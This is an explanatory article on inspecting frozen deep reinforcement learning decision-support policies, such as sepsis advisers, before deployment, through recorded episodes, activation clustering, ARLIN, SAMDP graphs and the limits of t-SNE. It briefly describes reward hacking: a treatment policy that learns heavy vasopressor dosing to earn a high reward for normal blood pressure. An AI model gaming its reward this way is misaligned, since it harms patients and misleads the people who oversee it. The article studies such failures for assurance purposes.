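# Inspecting deep reinforcement learning decision-support systems before deployment

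## What is inspected, and why average performance is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that well-scored actions become more likely. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The method first became known for playing board games and video games. Engineers have since tried it on intensive-care treatment, driving and the defence of computer networks. In *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance*, Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues (2023) cite air combat and nuclear plant optimisation as uses where a small mistake can lead to the loss of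 lives and equipment.

The policy is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to an action or a recommendation. Analysts inspect the policy once it is frozen, meaning that training has ended and its weights no longer change. They can therefore run it a thousand times and know that every run uses the same rule.

### The decision problem

For example, a doctor treating sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, in intensive care decides every few hours how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. The state is the patient's actual condition, and the observation is the part of it that monitors and charts record. An action is a pair of doses. The reward is a number that follows each action, and it might be large for survival at discharge and small for signs of improvement along the way. One patient's stay is one episode.

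Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the compact form, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- R gives the reward for taking an action in a state.
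- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Training tries to raise the return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor is worth checking early in an inspection because a policy trained with a low one had little reason to avoid harm that comes late.

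"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The policy rarely sees that state in full. In Murphy's example, a robot's camera shows a door, but many places in the building have a door like it, and each place may call for a different move. Designers handle this by giving the policy its last few observations or by using a network with memory. Such a policy can act differently at two moments with identical current readings, so a useful recording includes the history as well as the latest reading.

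A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under this policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that in some state a low dose has an action value of 80 and a high dose has 60, and the policy chooses the low dose with probability 0.75. Then V(s) is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75. An action's advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is 5 for the low dose and −15 for the high dose.

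Value-based methods, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), train a network to estimate Q(s,a) and then select the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a policy, called the actor, and a critic, whose value estimates are used to evaluate the actor's choices. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. An analyst inspecting a DQN will therefore find an estimate for every available action, whereas A2C and PPO provide action probabilities and, if the developers kept the critic, an estimate of the current state's value. All of these are the network's estimates, and they can be badly wrong in exactly the states that matter.

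### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Developers write the rules of a conventional program directly. If the software recommends a vasopressor below a certain blood pressure, a reviewer can find the line of code that sets the threshold, dispute it and change it. The developers of a reinforcement-learning system instead write a reward and a training procedure, and the system learns its behaviour during training.

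Reading the reward does not reveal how a policy will behave. A reward scores results without specifying how to achieve them, and it may score the wrong results. Murphy describes the second problem, usually called reward hacking, as a policy earning a high reward in a way its designers did not want. If a treatment policy were rewarded only for normal blood pressure, it might learn to give every patient heavy doses of vasopressors, and its developers would see an excellent return.

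Reading the network does not help much either. Qing and colleagues note that nobody can feasibly explain the whole network by tracing each parameter, so even experts cannot tell which input features led to an action. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the system's engineers are in the same position as its users, because neither group can interpret the weights that hold its knowledge. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still lists opacity as a critical limitation, and observes that researchers rarely examine the quality of a policy's individual actions, which would show where the policy is robust and where it needs more training.

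So the analyst has to find the behaviour by watching and testing, and to persist even when nothing looks wrong. A policy can do well in the scenario it was trained on but badly in a slightly different one, and testing only the training scenario will not reveal this.

### Acting and advising

Some policies directly determine what happens, as when a parking controller turns the wheel. A decision-support system recommends an action to a person who makes the final decision. The same network could serve in either role, but the evidence needed to approve it differs. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a commentary by the developers of a well-known reinforcement-learning system for sepsis, presents the system as a possible aid to clinicians and calls it "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses by itself.

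With an adviser, the outcome depends on what the person does with the advice. People often set it aside. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, at a cost of nearly 6% in profitability. They then ask what partial compliance does to a policy that would be the best possible if people always obeyed it. In their model the person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise falls back on habit, so that the policy in force is a mixture:

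effective policy = θ × (recommended policy) + (1 − θ) × (habitual policy)

The mixture can perform worse than either policy alone, as their example shows. A doctor's habitual treatment leads safely to a good outcome. The algorithm recommends a new treatment that is slightly better if followed up correctly, but the doctor has no experience with it and by habit would follow it up badly. With a discount factor of 0.5, the habitual policy alone has a return of 0.50 and the algorithm alone 0.55. If the doctor takes the advice half the time, independently at each step, then half the patients start the new treatment, half of those get the wrong follow-up, and the return drops to 0.275. In this example, the advice is better than no advice only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time.

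Partial compliance can also improve results. When Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change the example so that the doctor's habitual follow-up is the better one, their formula gives half-followed advice a return of 0.775, well above what either the doctor or the adviser achieves alone. They recommend that developers test how performance varies with compliance before deployment. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) train an adviser that accounts for the probability of compliance and can withhold advice that would add little.

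A standard simulator models none of this. It carries out every recommendation immediately and in full, which amounts to setting θ to 1. The return it calculates for an adviser is therefore that of a different system, in which the doctor always follows the advice.

Real doctors are also more selective than a fixed probability suggests. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult sepsis cases with computer advice. The adviser was a deep-learning model that ranks treatments by predicted mortality, not a reinforcement-learning policy, but it too made recommendations that the doctor could accept or reject. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one, as judged by a panel of experts, in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed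 the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a dose close to the recommended one did far better than those who chose something very different. Physicians without advice chose optimally in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly different from 56.3%, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped. It does show that the quality of the recommendations was a poor predictor of the quality of the decisions. Presentation also mattered, as physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid, drawn from the same model, chose optimally in only 42.9% of decisions.

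### Two policies with the same average

Developers usually summarize a policy by its mean return over a batch of test episodes. A policy that scores 90 in every episode has the same mean return as one that scores 100 in 95% of episodes and minus 100 in the other 5%, because 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. But if minus 100 represents a patient's death or a car crash, almost everyone would consider the second policy worse.

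Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that infinitely many distributions of returns share any given mean. They imagine a kitchen robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, about once a week. They propose scoring a policy by its mean return minus α times the spread of its returns, where the user picks α according to how much unpredictability is acceptable in the application. They prefer to measure spread by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a return from the median, because a few outliers barely change it.

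That choice fails to distinguish the two policies above. The erratic policy's median return is 100, and 95% of its episodes return exactly that, so its median deviation is 0, the same as the steady policy's. The interquartile range, which Flageat and colleagues offer as an alternative, is also 0. The standard deviation, which they also try, is about 44. With α = 1, it lowers the erratic policy's score to 46 and leaves the steady policy's at 90. A measure designed to resist outliers will miss failures that are outliers, as safety failures often are.

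The full distribution of returns does not show where failures occur. The 5% failure rate could come from a small risk in every episode, whatever the starting point, or from a policy that always fails on one test configuration in twenty and never on the others. (A test configuration is the starting condition and settings of one episode.) Both cases produce the same distribution of returns. But if the failures cluster in a failure region, a hospital or an operator can keep the policy away from it once somebody has found it. Clustering also makes the average sensitive to how often such configurations occur. If they make up 30% of cases in use instead of 5%, the mean falls from 90 to 40, although the policy has not changed.

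The sepsis adviser that Sivaraman and colleagues studied shows a milder version of this in patient data. Across the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations scored an estimated 2.97 points higher than the original clinicians' decisions on a scale that combines survival with changes in severity of illness. Among patients for whom the viable treatments varied widely, the recommendations scored an estimated 1.43 points lower than the clinicians' decisions. That difference alone is too uncertain to show that the model was worse than the doctors for these patients, but the drop relative to the other patients was significant. Splitting the patients by severity of illness, the obvious check, would have missed the drop, because the model did about as well for the sickest patients as for everyone else. More broadly, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) note in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*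 that retrospective measures associate reinforcement-learning policies for sepsis with lower mortality, while studies with clinicians suggest that many of the recommendations are spurious.

### What an inspection has to answer

An analyst inspecting a frozen policy must determine what it usually does, where it fails, and what it will do in situations nobody has tested.

The first question matters even when returns are good, because policies with similar returns can behave quite differently. Flageat and colleagues' kitchen robot might fetch its ingredients by a new route each morning without losing reward, but a person sharing the kitchen could no longer anticipate where it would go. A good answer to the question about failure identifies conditions that a user can recognise in advance. A ward can act on "it underdoses patients with kidney failure", but not on "it fails in 5% of episodes".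 The question about untested situations is the hardest of the three, because any test covers a finite number of cases and others will arise in use.

The evidence an analyst can gather depends on what they can access. Recorded episodes, which show the policy's habits, must come from a simulator or an existing training log. Collecting activations, the numbers inside the network as it handles each input, requires the weights and an environment to run the policy in; Tapley and colleagues' ARLIN toolkit uses these activations. Searching for failures requires a simulator that can start from any chosen configuration, and a training log can suggest where to look. Experiments that alter what the policy observes also require a simulator and often the weights, as in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2024), which studies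 a strategy game called CyberStrike. Fitting a simplified copy, such as a decision tree, requires only the ability to query the policy on many states, but a formal proof about the network itself requires its weights. Where no simulator is trustworthy, as in much of medicine, analysts use past records of what people decided and what happened next. Experiments with human readers require the policy's outputs or explanations and participants similar to the people who will use them.

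## Patterns in recorded episodes

The most direct way to examine a frozen policy is to run it many times and record the observation, action and reward at each step. The record can also include the value estimates or action probabilities that the network outputs. An analyst can use all of these without looking at the network's internal layers.

A thousand episodes are too many to watch, and most of what happens in them is routine. Analysts use programs to pick out moments worth watching or to sort the episodes by type.

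### Picking moments to watch

An early method ranks moments by how much the choice of action matters. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. In their driving example, a choice between two city streets matters little if both lead to the same arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. The program runs the policy, computes I(s) at every step and keeps a list of the highest-scoring states so far. Once the list is full, a new state gets in by beating the lowest score on it. Since a single frame means little without context, the program saves a short clip around each state. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps, each ending ten steps after the important state.

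Such a list can end up containing five nearly identical crises. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that one if the new state scores higher, which lets less dramatic situations stay on the list. People who watched either kind of summary were better at telling strong policies from weak ones than people who watched random clips.

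The ranking relies on the policy's own value estimates. Suppose a sepsis policy chooses between two doses, and the summary has room for two clips:

| Patient state | Estimated Q (low dose, high dose) | Estimated importance | True Q (low dose, high dose) | True importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 60 | 20 | 78, 62 | 16 |
| B | 51, 52 | 1 | 50, −40 | 90 |
| C | 35, −25 | 60 | 33, −20 | 53 |

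The summary shows C and A, where the policy correctly gives the low dose. It leaves out B, where the policy gives the high dose because its Q-value is 52, compared with 51 for the low dose. That choice does great harm. The same error in Q causes the bad decision and keeps it out of the summary. The error may have arisen because training included few patients like B.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor policy's estimates may give low scores to states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining scores from several policies. They also point out that the formula depends on the worst available action, which may be one that no sensible policy would take. When there are many actions, almost every state has some disastrous option, so a large gap means little.

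### Scoring every step

In *IXDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) compute up to seven measures at each step and scale each one to the range −1 to 1. They call their approach interestingness analysis because an unusual value marks a moment that a person may want to look into.

| Measure | What the toolkit computes |
|---|---|
| Value | The estimated state value, rescaled so that the lowest in the whole record is −1 and the highest is 1 |
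| Confidence | 1 − 2J, where J is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely |
| Goal conduciveness | How steeply the estimated value has just risen or fallen |
| Incongruity | r + γV(present state) − V(previous state), divided by the range of rewards; this is the gap between what happened and what the critic estimated |
| Riskiness | The gap between the best and worst Q or, if the policy has no Q, 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest action probabilities |
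| Stochasticity | How widely the predicted returns spread, for networks that predict a full distribution |
| Familiarity | How closely several separately trained models agree about the next state |

J is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its largest possible value. A policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 has a Confidence of −0.62 and a Riskiness of 0. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, Confidence is 0.43 and Riskiness is 0.8.

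Some of these names suggest more than the formulas measure. When the toolkit computes Riskiness from probabilities, it does not include the consequences of a wrong action, and Sequeira and Gervasio concede that the result will usually resemble Confidence. Value is relative to the record, so even an excellent policy scores −1 at its worst recorded moment.

Confidence does not measure skill either. One of the three policies Sequeira and Gervasio tested made a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, jump forward. It did so consistently well, with a mean Confidence of −0.8. Another played battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and achieved its main objective in only 36% of episodes, with a mean Confidence near 0. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but changes within an episode were easier to interpret. For the Hopper's foot joint, Confidence peaked at about 0.3 as the robot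 prepared to jump. It was lowest in mid-air, where the foot has little effect, so a low score may simply mean that the choice of action does not matter.

### Sorting episodes into kinds

The third policy played Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio recorded 1,000 episodes, each ending when the policy lost a life, and averaged every measure over each episode. They calculated the distance between every pair of episodes and used a clustering algorithm that repeatedly merged the closest groups. A standard index of cluster quality was best at 14 groups, but they chose five for a better balance between the number of groups and their sizes, so the boundaries between groups are partly a matter of convenience.

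The groups were still informative. The policy's mean return was 110, with a standard deviation of 143, and few episodes scored near that mean. The largest group had 451 episodes and averaged 12 points, while another had 226 episodes and averaged 318. A third group contained 70 copies of the same episode, which lasted 740 steps and scored 359 points, with the ball bouncing above the wall and destroying it from behind. A fourth contained 63 copies of a failure in which, after 166 steps, the policy missed the ball near the bottom right. A developer can reproduce and investigate a failure like that. Because of the repetition, the 1,000 episodes also amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

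StarCraft better illustrates what clustering could offer a user. The policy commands a Blue force that has to destroy an enemy command centre and can capture buildings on the way to gain either Banshee aircraft or armoured Siege Tanks. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) compared whole episodes instead of averages, using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two sequences to line up similar parts before measuring the distance between them.

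They described seven behaviour clusters. The main division was between episodes that began with Marines and those that began with Marauders, two types of infantry. In two of the Marine clusters, the policy captured the Banshees and sent them against the command centre. In three clusters it captured Siege Tanks and then mostly wandered, with a mean Confidence between −0.25 and −0.37. A commander can check the starting troops and the available buildings before a battle. The algorithm only grouped the episodes, though, and people had to watch the replays to find out what each group had in common. In every cluster, mean Riskiness was within 0.13 of mean Confidence, which supports the concession about Riskiness.

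### Linking a score to features of the situation

When a measure takes an unusual value, the analyst will want to know which aspects of the situation are associated with it. Sequeira and colleagues described each moment of the StarCraft battles with 529 readable features, such as the health of each force and its distance from the enemy. They then trained a second model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each measure from these features. They applied a method called SHAP to this model to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered a given prediction relative to the model's average prediction. These contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions.

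Over the whole record, the features with the largest SHAP shares in Value were the distance to the command centre, the health of both forces and whether the policy was attacking the centre. SHAP can also help explain a single moment. In one episode, Confidence in the orders for the Banshees, normally high, dropped suddenly at about step 85. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command centre while the ground troops fought enemy Marauders, and the SHAP shares indicated the same events. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the ground battle forced the Banshees to come and help. They suggest retraining the policy to keep ground troops out of such fights once it has aircraft.

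The attribution shares explain the second model's predictions, not the policy's computation, so they are reliable only if that model is accurate. It predicted Goal conduciveness and Incongruity so poorly that Sequeira and colleagues did not use it for those measures. They report good accuracy for the other measures, but they tested on a random 20% of individual steps. Most test steps therefore had near-identical neighbours in the training data, and accuracy on entirely new episodes could be lower.

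### A foraging policy studied like an animal

Researchers who study animals have always had to infer strategy from behaviour. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) applies those researchers' tools to policies that forage in ForageWorld, a simulated environment built for the purpose. The arena is a 96 by 96 grid with a new layout in every episode, and the policy sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Cows provide food but run out locally, so the policy has to leave a patch and come back later, while lakes never run dry. Predators give chase when they have a line of sight, and sleep restores energy but prevents movement. Episodes usually end in death. The reward at each step is 0.5 if health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and it falls by 0.2 for each one that is below.

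Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the policies with PPO for three billion steps. The network was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory, in this case 512 numbers, from one step to the next. They also trained it to output its own position relative to where it started. Then they froze the weights and recorded behaviour in arenas the policies had never encountered.

A policy's path began with loops that widened and rotated around the starting point, much like the search paths of ants and bees. Later, the policy took direct routes back to food patches it had already found and occasionally returned to the start. A clustering algorithm that used only turning angles and step lengths found three kinds of movement. Short-range movement occurred mostly near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. Policies without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

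Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to find out how a policy chooses among known patches. The model multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the policy returns to a given patch. They used 7,978 decisions by five policies and treated each decision as made 50 steps before the policy ate at the patch.

| History of the patch | Coefficient |
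|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 |
| Error in the policy's own position estimate | 0.095 |
| Predator encounters | −0.093 |
| Past eating | −0.080 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 |
| Past drinking | 0.007 (not significant) |

The first two variables have the largest effects. On the model's scale, one more unit of cow count multiplies the odds of a return by 1.70, and one more unit of time since the last visit multiplies them by 0.55. The other effects are small, and the weakest may not be real, because the regression treats all the decisions as independent although many come from the same episode. For one of these small effects, the paper describes a mild preference for patches where the policy had stayed longer, but the negative coefficient indicates the opposite. Together, the variables predict the choices only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12.

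In the last part of the analysis, Simmons-Edler and colleagues examined the network itself. They tried to read the policy's past and future positions from its 512 memory values, h, using a linear formula, position = Ah + b, with separate A and b for each time offset. They fitted A and b by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so keeps the fit stable when some memory units are inactive. They used the first 75% of each episode for fitting and the rest for testing. The formulas beat a baseline of average displacement for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and in the future, and a single formula worked across many arenas. They could read position relative to the starting point, but not position relative to the policy's own body.

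The developers interpret the positions that can be read from the network as memory and planning that emerged without an explicit model of the world. Their control experiment weakens the claim that these emerged. When they removed the additional task that trained the network to report its position, accuracy fell to chance, so the positions were readable because of that training. The movement patterns hardly changed without the task, which suggests that the looping and the return trips do not depend on a position code of this kind. A readable future position also does not establish that the network has a plan. A policy at the edge of the arena can only move along the edge or inwards, so its present position is already partly predictive of where it will be in 50 steps.

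### When the reward curve looks fine

Developers normally follow training on a graph of reward over time. In ForageWorld several differences were hard or impossible to see on it:

- Policies that could see only forwards ended up with similar rewards to the others but searched differently. They travelled far from the start earlier in training and often combed small areas densely. The behavioural data for them cover only early and mid-training.
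- Removing 90% of the network's connections left the reward unchanged but made positions easier to read from the memory.
- Early in training, policies stayed near the starting point and waited. After about 20,000 updates they switched abruptly to long trips and began making tools far more often, a change that the reward reflected only in part.
- Policies that could not harm predators moved in much the same way and survived about as long as those that could. The normal policies were therefore surviving mainly by evasion, although they were able to fight.

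*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) examines the training process. The policies it studies attack simulated company networks in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and earn a reward for each computer they take over. At the strategic level, the paper's framework divides attacks into an early and a late phase, separated by the point at which half of the network is compromised. At the tactical level, it tracks the estimated value of each action, the prediction errors that drive learning, and how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions.

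At the tactical level, preferences among actions formed during training. In networks of 22 and 100 computers, cracking a password store had the highest average value by episode 35. In a network of 500, probing remote machines to see whether they ran Windows had the highest average value by episode 40. These values are averaged over many states, so they do not show when the policy would choose either action.

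In the largest network, one PPO policy tried a variety of actions for the first 18 episodes of training, and its reward improved. Between episodes 19 and 25, its entropy fell almost to zero, meaning that it gave nearly all the probability to one action, while its reward kept rising. The reward fell only after that, and it never recovered. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the policy always preferred the same attempt to connect to a Git server, which stores program code. Goel and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy caused the loss of reward. The order of events fits that explanation, but they did not restore the policy's variety to see whether the reward would return.

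In a smaller network, disabling the policy's most valuable attack halfway through training raised the average prediction error about sevenfold, while the reward dipped only briefly as the policy found other ways in. A common technique that replays surprising experiences more often lowered the reward in the two largest networks. The reward curve revealed that failure, but only the prediction errors, which stayed high for much longer than usual, suggested its cause.

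Reward alone is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) warns that reward can appear to rise while a policy gets worse. But in the paper's own example, a policy that balances a pole on a cart, the action probabilities became less decisive from about episode 650, and the rewards became more erratic at around the same time.

These signals come from training, and an analyst who receives only the frozen weights cannot reconstruct them. If a training log exists, it is worth checking how the entropy was changing when the developers saved the policy. The PPO attacker's recent rewards could have looked healthy if someone had saved it soon after its collapse.

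### Unvisited states and unproven causes

A record covers only the states that the policy reached. If a dangerous situation arises in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent episodes will not include it. Recording more episodes helps with rare situations, but not with those that the policy's own actions prevent. For example, if a sepsis policy always starts with a low dose, its simulated episodes will never include a patient who has just received a high first dose. If a hospital doctor overrides the recommendation and gives a high dose, the policy's next recommendation will be for a state that is missing from the record.

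Recorded behaviour also cannot show whether a variable causes a decision or only correlates with it. The strongest result in the ForageWorld regression is that policies return to patches they visited recently. The regression omits distance, and recently visited patches are usually close. Placing the decision 50 steps before the meal makes this problem worse, because the chosen patch must be within 50 steps' walk, while the other patches may be much further away. The policies may be keeping track of when they last ate at each patch, or they may just be going to the closest food. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer them two equally distant patches, one visited recently and one long ago.

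## Patterns in the network's internal activations

An analyst who has the weights of a policy's network can record its activations as well as the policy's behaviour. A program can then group moments with similar activations, on the assumption that the network handles them in similar ways. This is quick and mostly automatic. The analyst can also change the activations while the policy runs and see whether its behaviour changes. This takes much more work, but it can show that an internal pattern affects the policy's choices.

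### The steps of the ARLIN toolkit

ARLIN, short for Assured RL Model Interrogation, is an open-source toolkit from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Tapley and colleagues demonstrate it on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. They downloaded a public policy that had learned the task with PPO and examined it in five steps:

1. **Record.** ARLIN runs the frozen policy and saves the observation, action, reward and step number at every moment, along with data from inside the network.
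2. **Reduce.** A method called t-SNE turns each high-dimensional record into a point on a flat map and tries to keep similar records close together. The analyst can colour the points by step number, by action or by the highest action probability.
3. **Cluster.** Two standard algorithms, MeanShift and K-means, group the records by whichever quantities the analyst selects.
4. **Average.** For each cluster, ARLIN computes the mean confidence, expected return and reward. Confidence here is just the probability of the most likely action, unlike the entropy-based score that Sequeira and Gervasio use. The expected return is the critic's estimate.
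5. **Link.** ARLIN draws a graph of how the policy moves from cluster to cluster.

Tapley and colleagues interpret four of the LunarLander clusters from their averages:

| Cluster | Stage of episode | Averages | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Start | Low confidence; lower expected return than cluster 20, another starting cluster | Poor starting position |
| 9 | Middle | High confidence, low reward, expected return near 0 | Late corrective manoeuvre |
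| 23 | End | Low expected return, low reward | Expected failure |
| 24 | End | High expected return, low reward | Unexpected failure |

They then looked at images from three of these clusters. In cluster 9 the craft was trying to move left to get between the flags. In cluster 23 it hit the ground hard and crashed. In cluster 24 it drifted off the screen, which ended the episode with neither a landing nor a crash.

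A failure is labeled "unexpected" when the critic's estimate at the final step is far too high. The critic estimates all the reward still to come, and at the final step only one reward, r, is left. The estimate V(s) should therefore be close to r, and the difference r − V(s) measures the critic's error. Suppose that both failures end with a reward of −100. If the critic's estimate was −90, the difference is only −10, and the failure was expected. If the estimate was 60, the difference is −160, and the estimate gave no warning of the failure even at the final step. An alarm that calls a human operator when the estimated value drops might catch failures like those in cluster 23, but it would miss those in cluster 24.

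The comparison doesn't work earlier in an episode, when V(s) covers many future rewards and r is only one of them, so a high estimate next to a low reward is normal. The mismatch is also an error by the critic, which does not choose the actions. The analyst can use it to find where the value estimates are unreliable, but still has to find out why the craft drifted away.

The interpretation of cluster 9 as a late manoeuvre is less certain. Tapley and colleagues infer the stage from the expected return, which tends to shrink as the episode nears its end. But an expected return near 0 could also come from an early moment of danger, when possible gains and losses cancel out. Checking the recorded step numbers would settle the question.

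### Linking clusters into a graph

The graph in the last step is a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), which comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016). A full Markov decision process for a video game has too many states and steps for a person to read. Baram and colleagues shrink it by treating each cluster as a single state, and everything the policy does between entering one cluster and entering the next as a single action, called a skill.

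The program estimates three quantities from the recorded episodes for each pair of clusters i and j:

- The transition probability P(i→j) is the number of moves from i to j divided by the number of all moves out of i.
- The skill length k is the average number of steps from entering i to leaving it for j.
- The skill reward is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ over those steps.

Suppose a craft leaves a hovering cluster 40 times, landing safely 30 times and crashing 10 times. The estimated transition probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If a landing is worth 100, a crash is worth −100, and the hovering lasts 10 steps without reward, then with γ = 0.99 the cluster's value is 0.99¹⁰ × (0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100), or about 45. For the whole graph, the values satisfy v = r + γᵏPv, which gives v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹r. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, but the minus sign follows from the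 first.) Baram and colleagues compare these values with the network's own estimates to check how well the graph fits the policy.

The transition probabilities describe the policy's choices only if the environment is deterministic. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) explicitly assumes that each skill leads to a fixed next cluster, so counting the transitions reveals which skills the policy selects. This assumption is reasonable for Atari games, but two patients who receive the same dose may respond differently. In a graph of a treatment policy, the counts would therefore reflect both the policy's choices and chance differences in how patients respond.

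The graph can also show routes that no episode took. Suppose craft that enter a cluster from the left always land and craft that enter from the right always crash. The graph merges them, so it appears to contain a route from the left to the crash. Baram and colleagues state that their model need not be Markovian, so the next cluster may depend on earlier ones. Before reporting a path to failure, an analyst should check that at least one recorded episode followed the whole path.

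Simplifying the graph can also hide failures. Baram and colleagues delete transitions with a probability below 0.1, so a cluster that leads to disaster one time in twenty would appear safe. ARLIN's option to display only the most probable connections has the same drawback.

Some evidence suggests that these graphs capture something real. Baram and colleagues built them for DQN policies that play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, using 120,000 recorded moments per game. They compared their chosen graph with 10,000 graphs made from random clusters, and none of the random graphs scored better on any of their criteria. This is an easy test to pass, since almost any sensible grouping should beat a random one.

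In a tougher test on new games, a program compared each game in progress with the transitions typical of the best and worst recorded games, and stopped it if it looked more like the worst. In Breakout, the games allowed to continue averaged 400 points, compared with 293 for all games. The gain was 20% in Seaquest and just under 5% in Pacman. These gains came from discarding games that seemed to be going badly, and the policy itself did not improve. The result suggests that the graph can give advance warning of a poor game, although the warning helped little in Pacman.

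### How t-SNE distorts the map

A t-SNE map is easy to over-interpret. For each point i, the method converts distances in the original data into the probability that another point j is its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and the sum runs over all points other than i. The program adjusts the width σᵢ so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the points on the flat map to bring the neighbour probabilities calculated from the map as close as it can to the original ones.

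Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and every term below it by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). The factor cancels, so the map stays the same. For example, if points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart across two clusters, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 makes them 1,001 and 1,009, which correspond to distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. Points in different clusters are now only 0.4% further apart than points in the same one, but the t-SNE map still shows the clusters as clearly as before.

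*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that even a perfectly clustered map doesn't reveal how strongly the original data were clustered. It also proves that nearly identical datasets can produce completely different maps. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed two clear clusters on the map.

The most important limitation of t-SNE for safety is how it handles outliers. It provably cannot draw one point very far from all the others, and in practice it often places distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. A rare and dangerous state could therefore appear in the middle of a cluster of routine ones.

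ARLIN's clusters may still be real. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE displays clusters when the original data contain well-separated ones. But an analyst can't tell from the map alone whether the original data contain them. Distances between clusters on the map can also mislead. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that t-SNE and UMAP, a popular alternative, separate clusters well but preserve distances poorly. Two other methods, densMAP and UMATO, better preserve distances and the density of each cluster. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also warns that clusters people find on such maps may not be clusters in the original data.

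The effect of map distortion on later steps depends on which data the clustering algorithm uses. Baram and colleagues cluster on the two map coordinates plus the value estimate, so any distortion carries over into their graph. ARLIN users choose the data to cluster and can avoid this problem by using the original activations.

### Cluster settings and ambiguous averages

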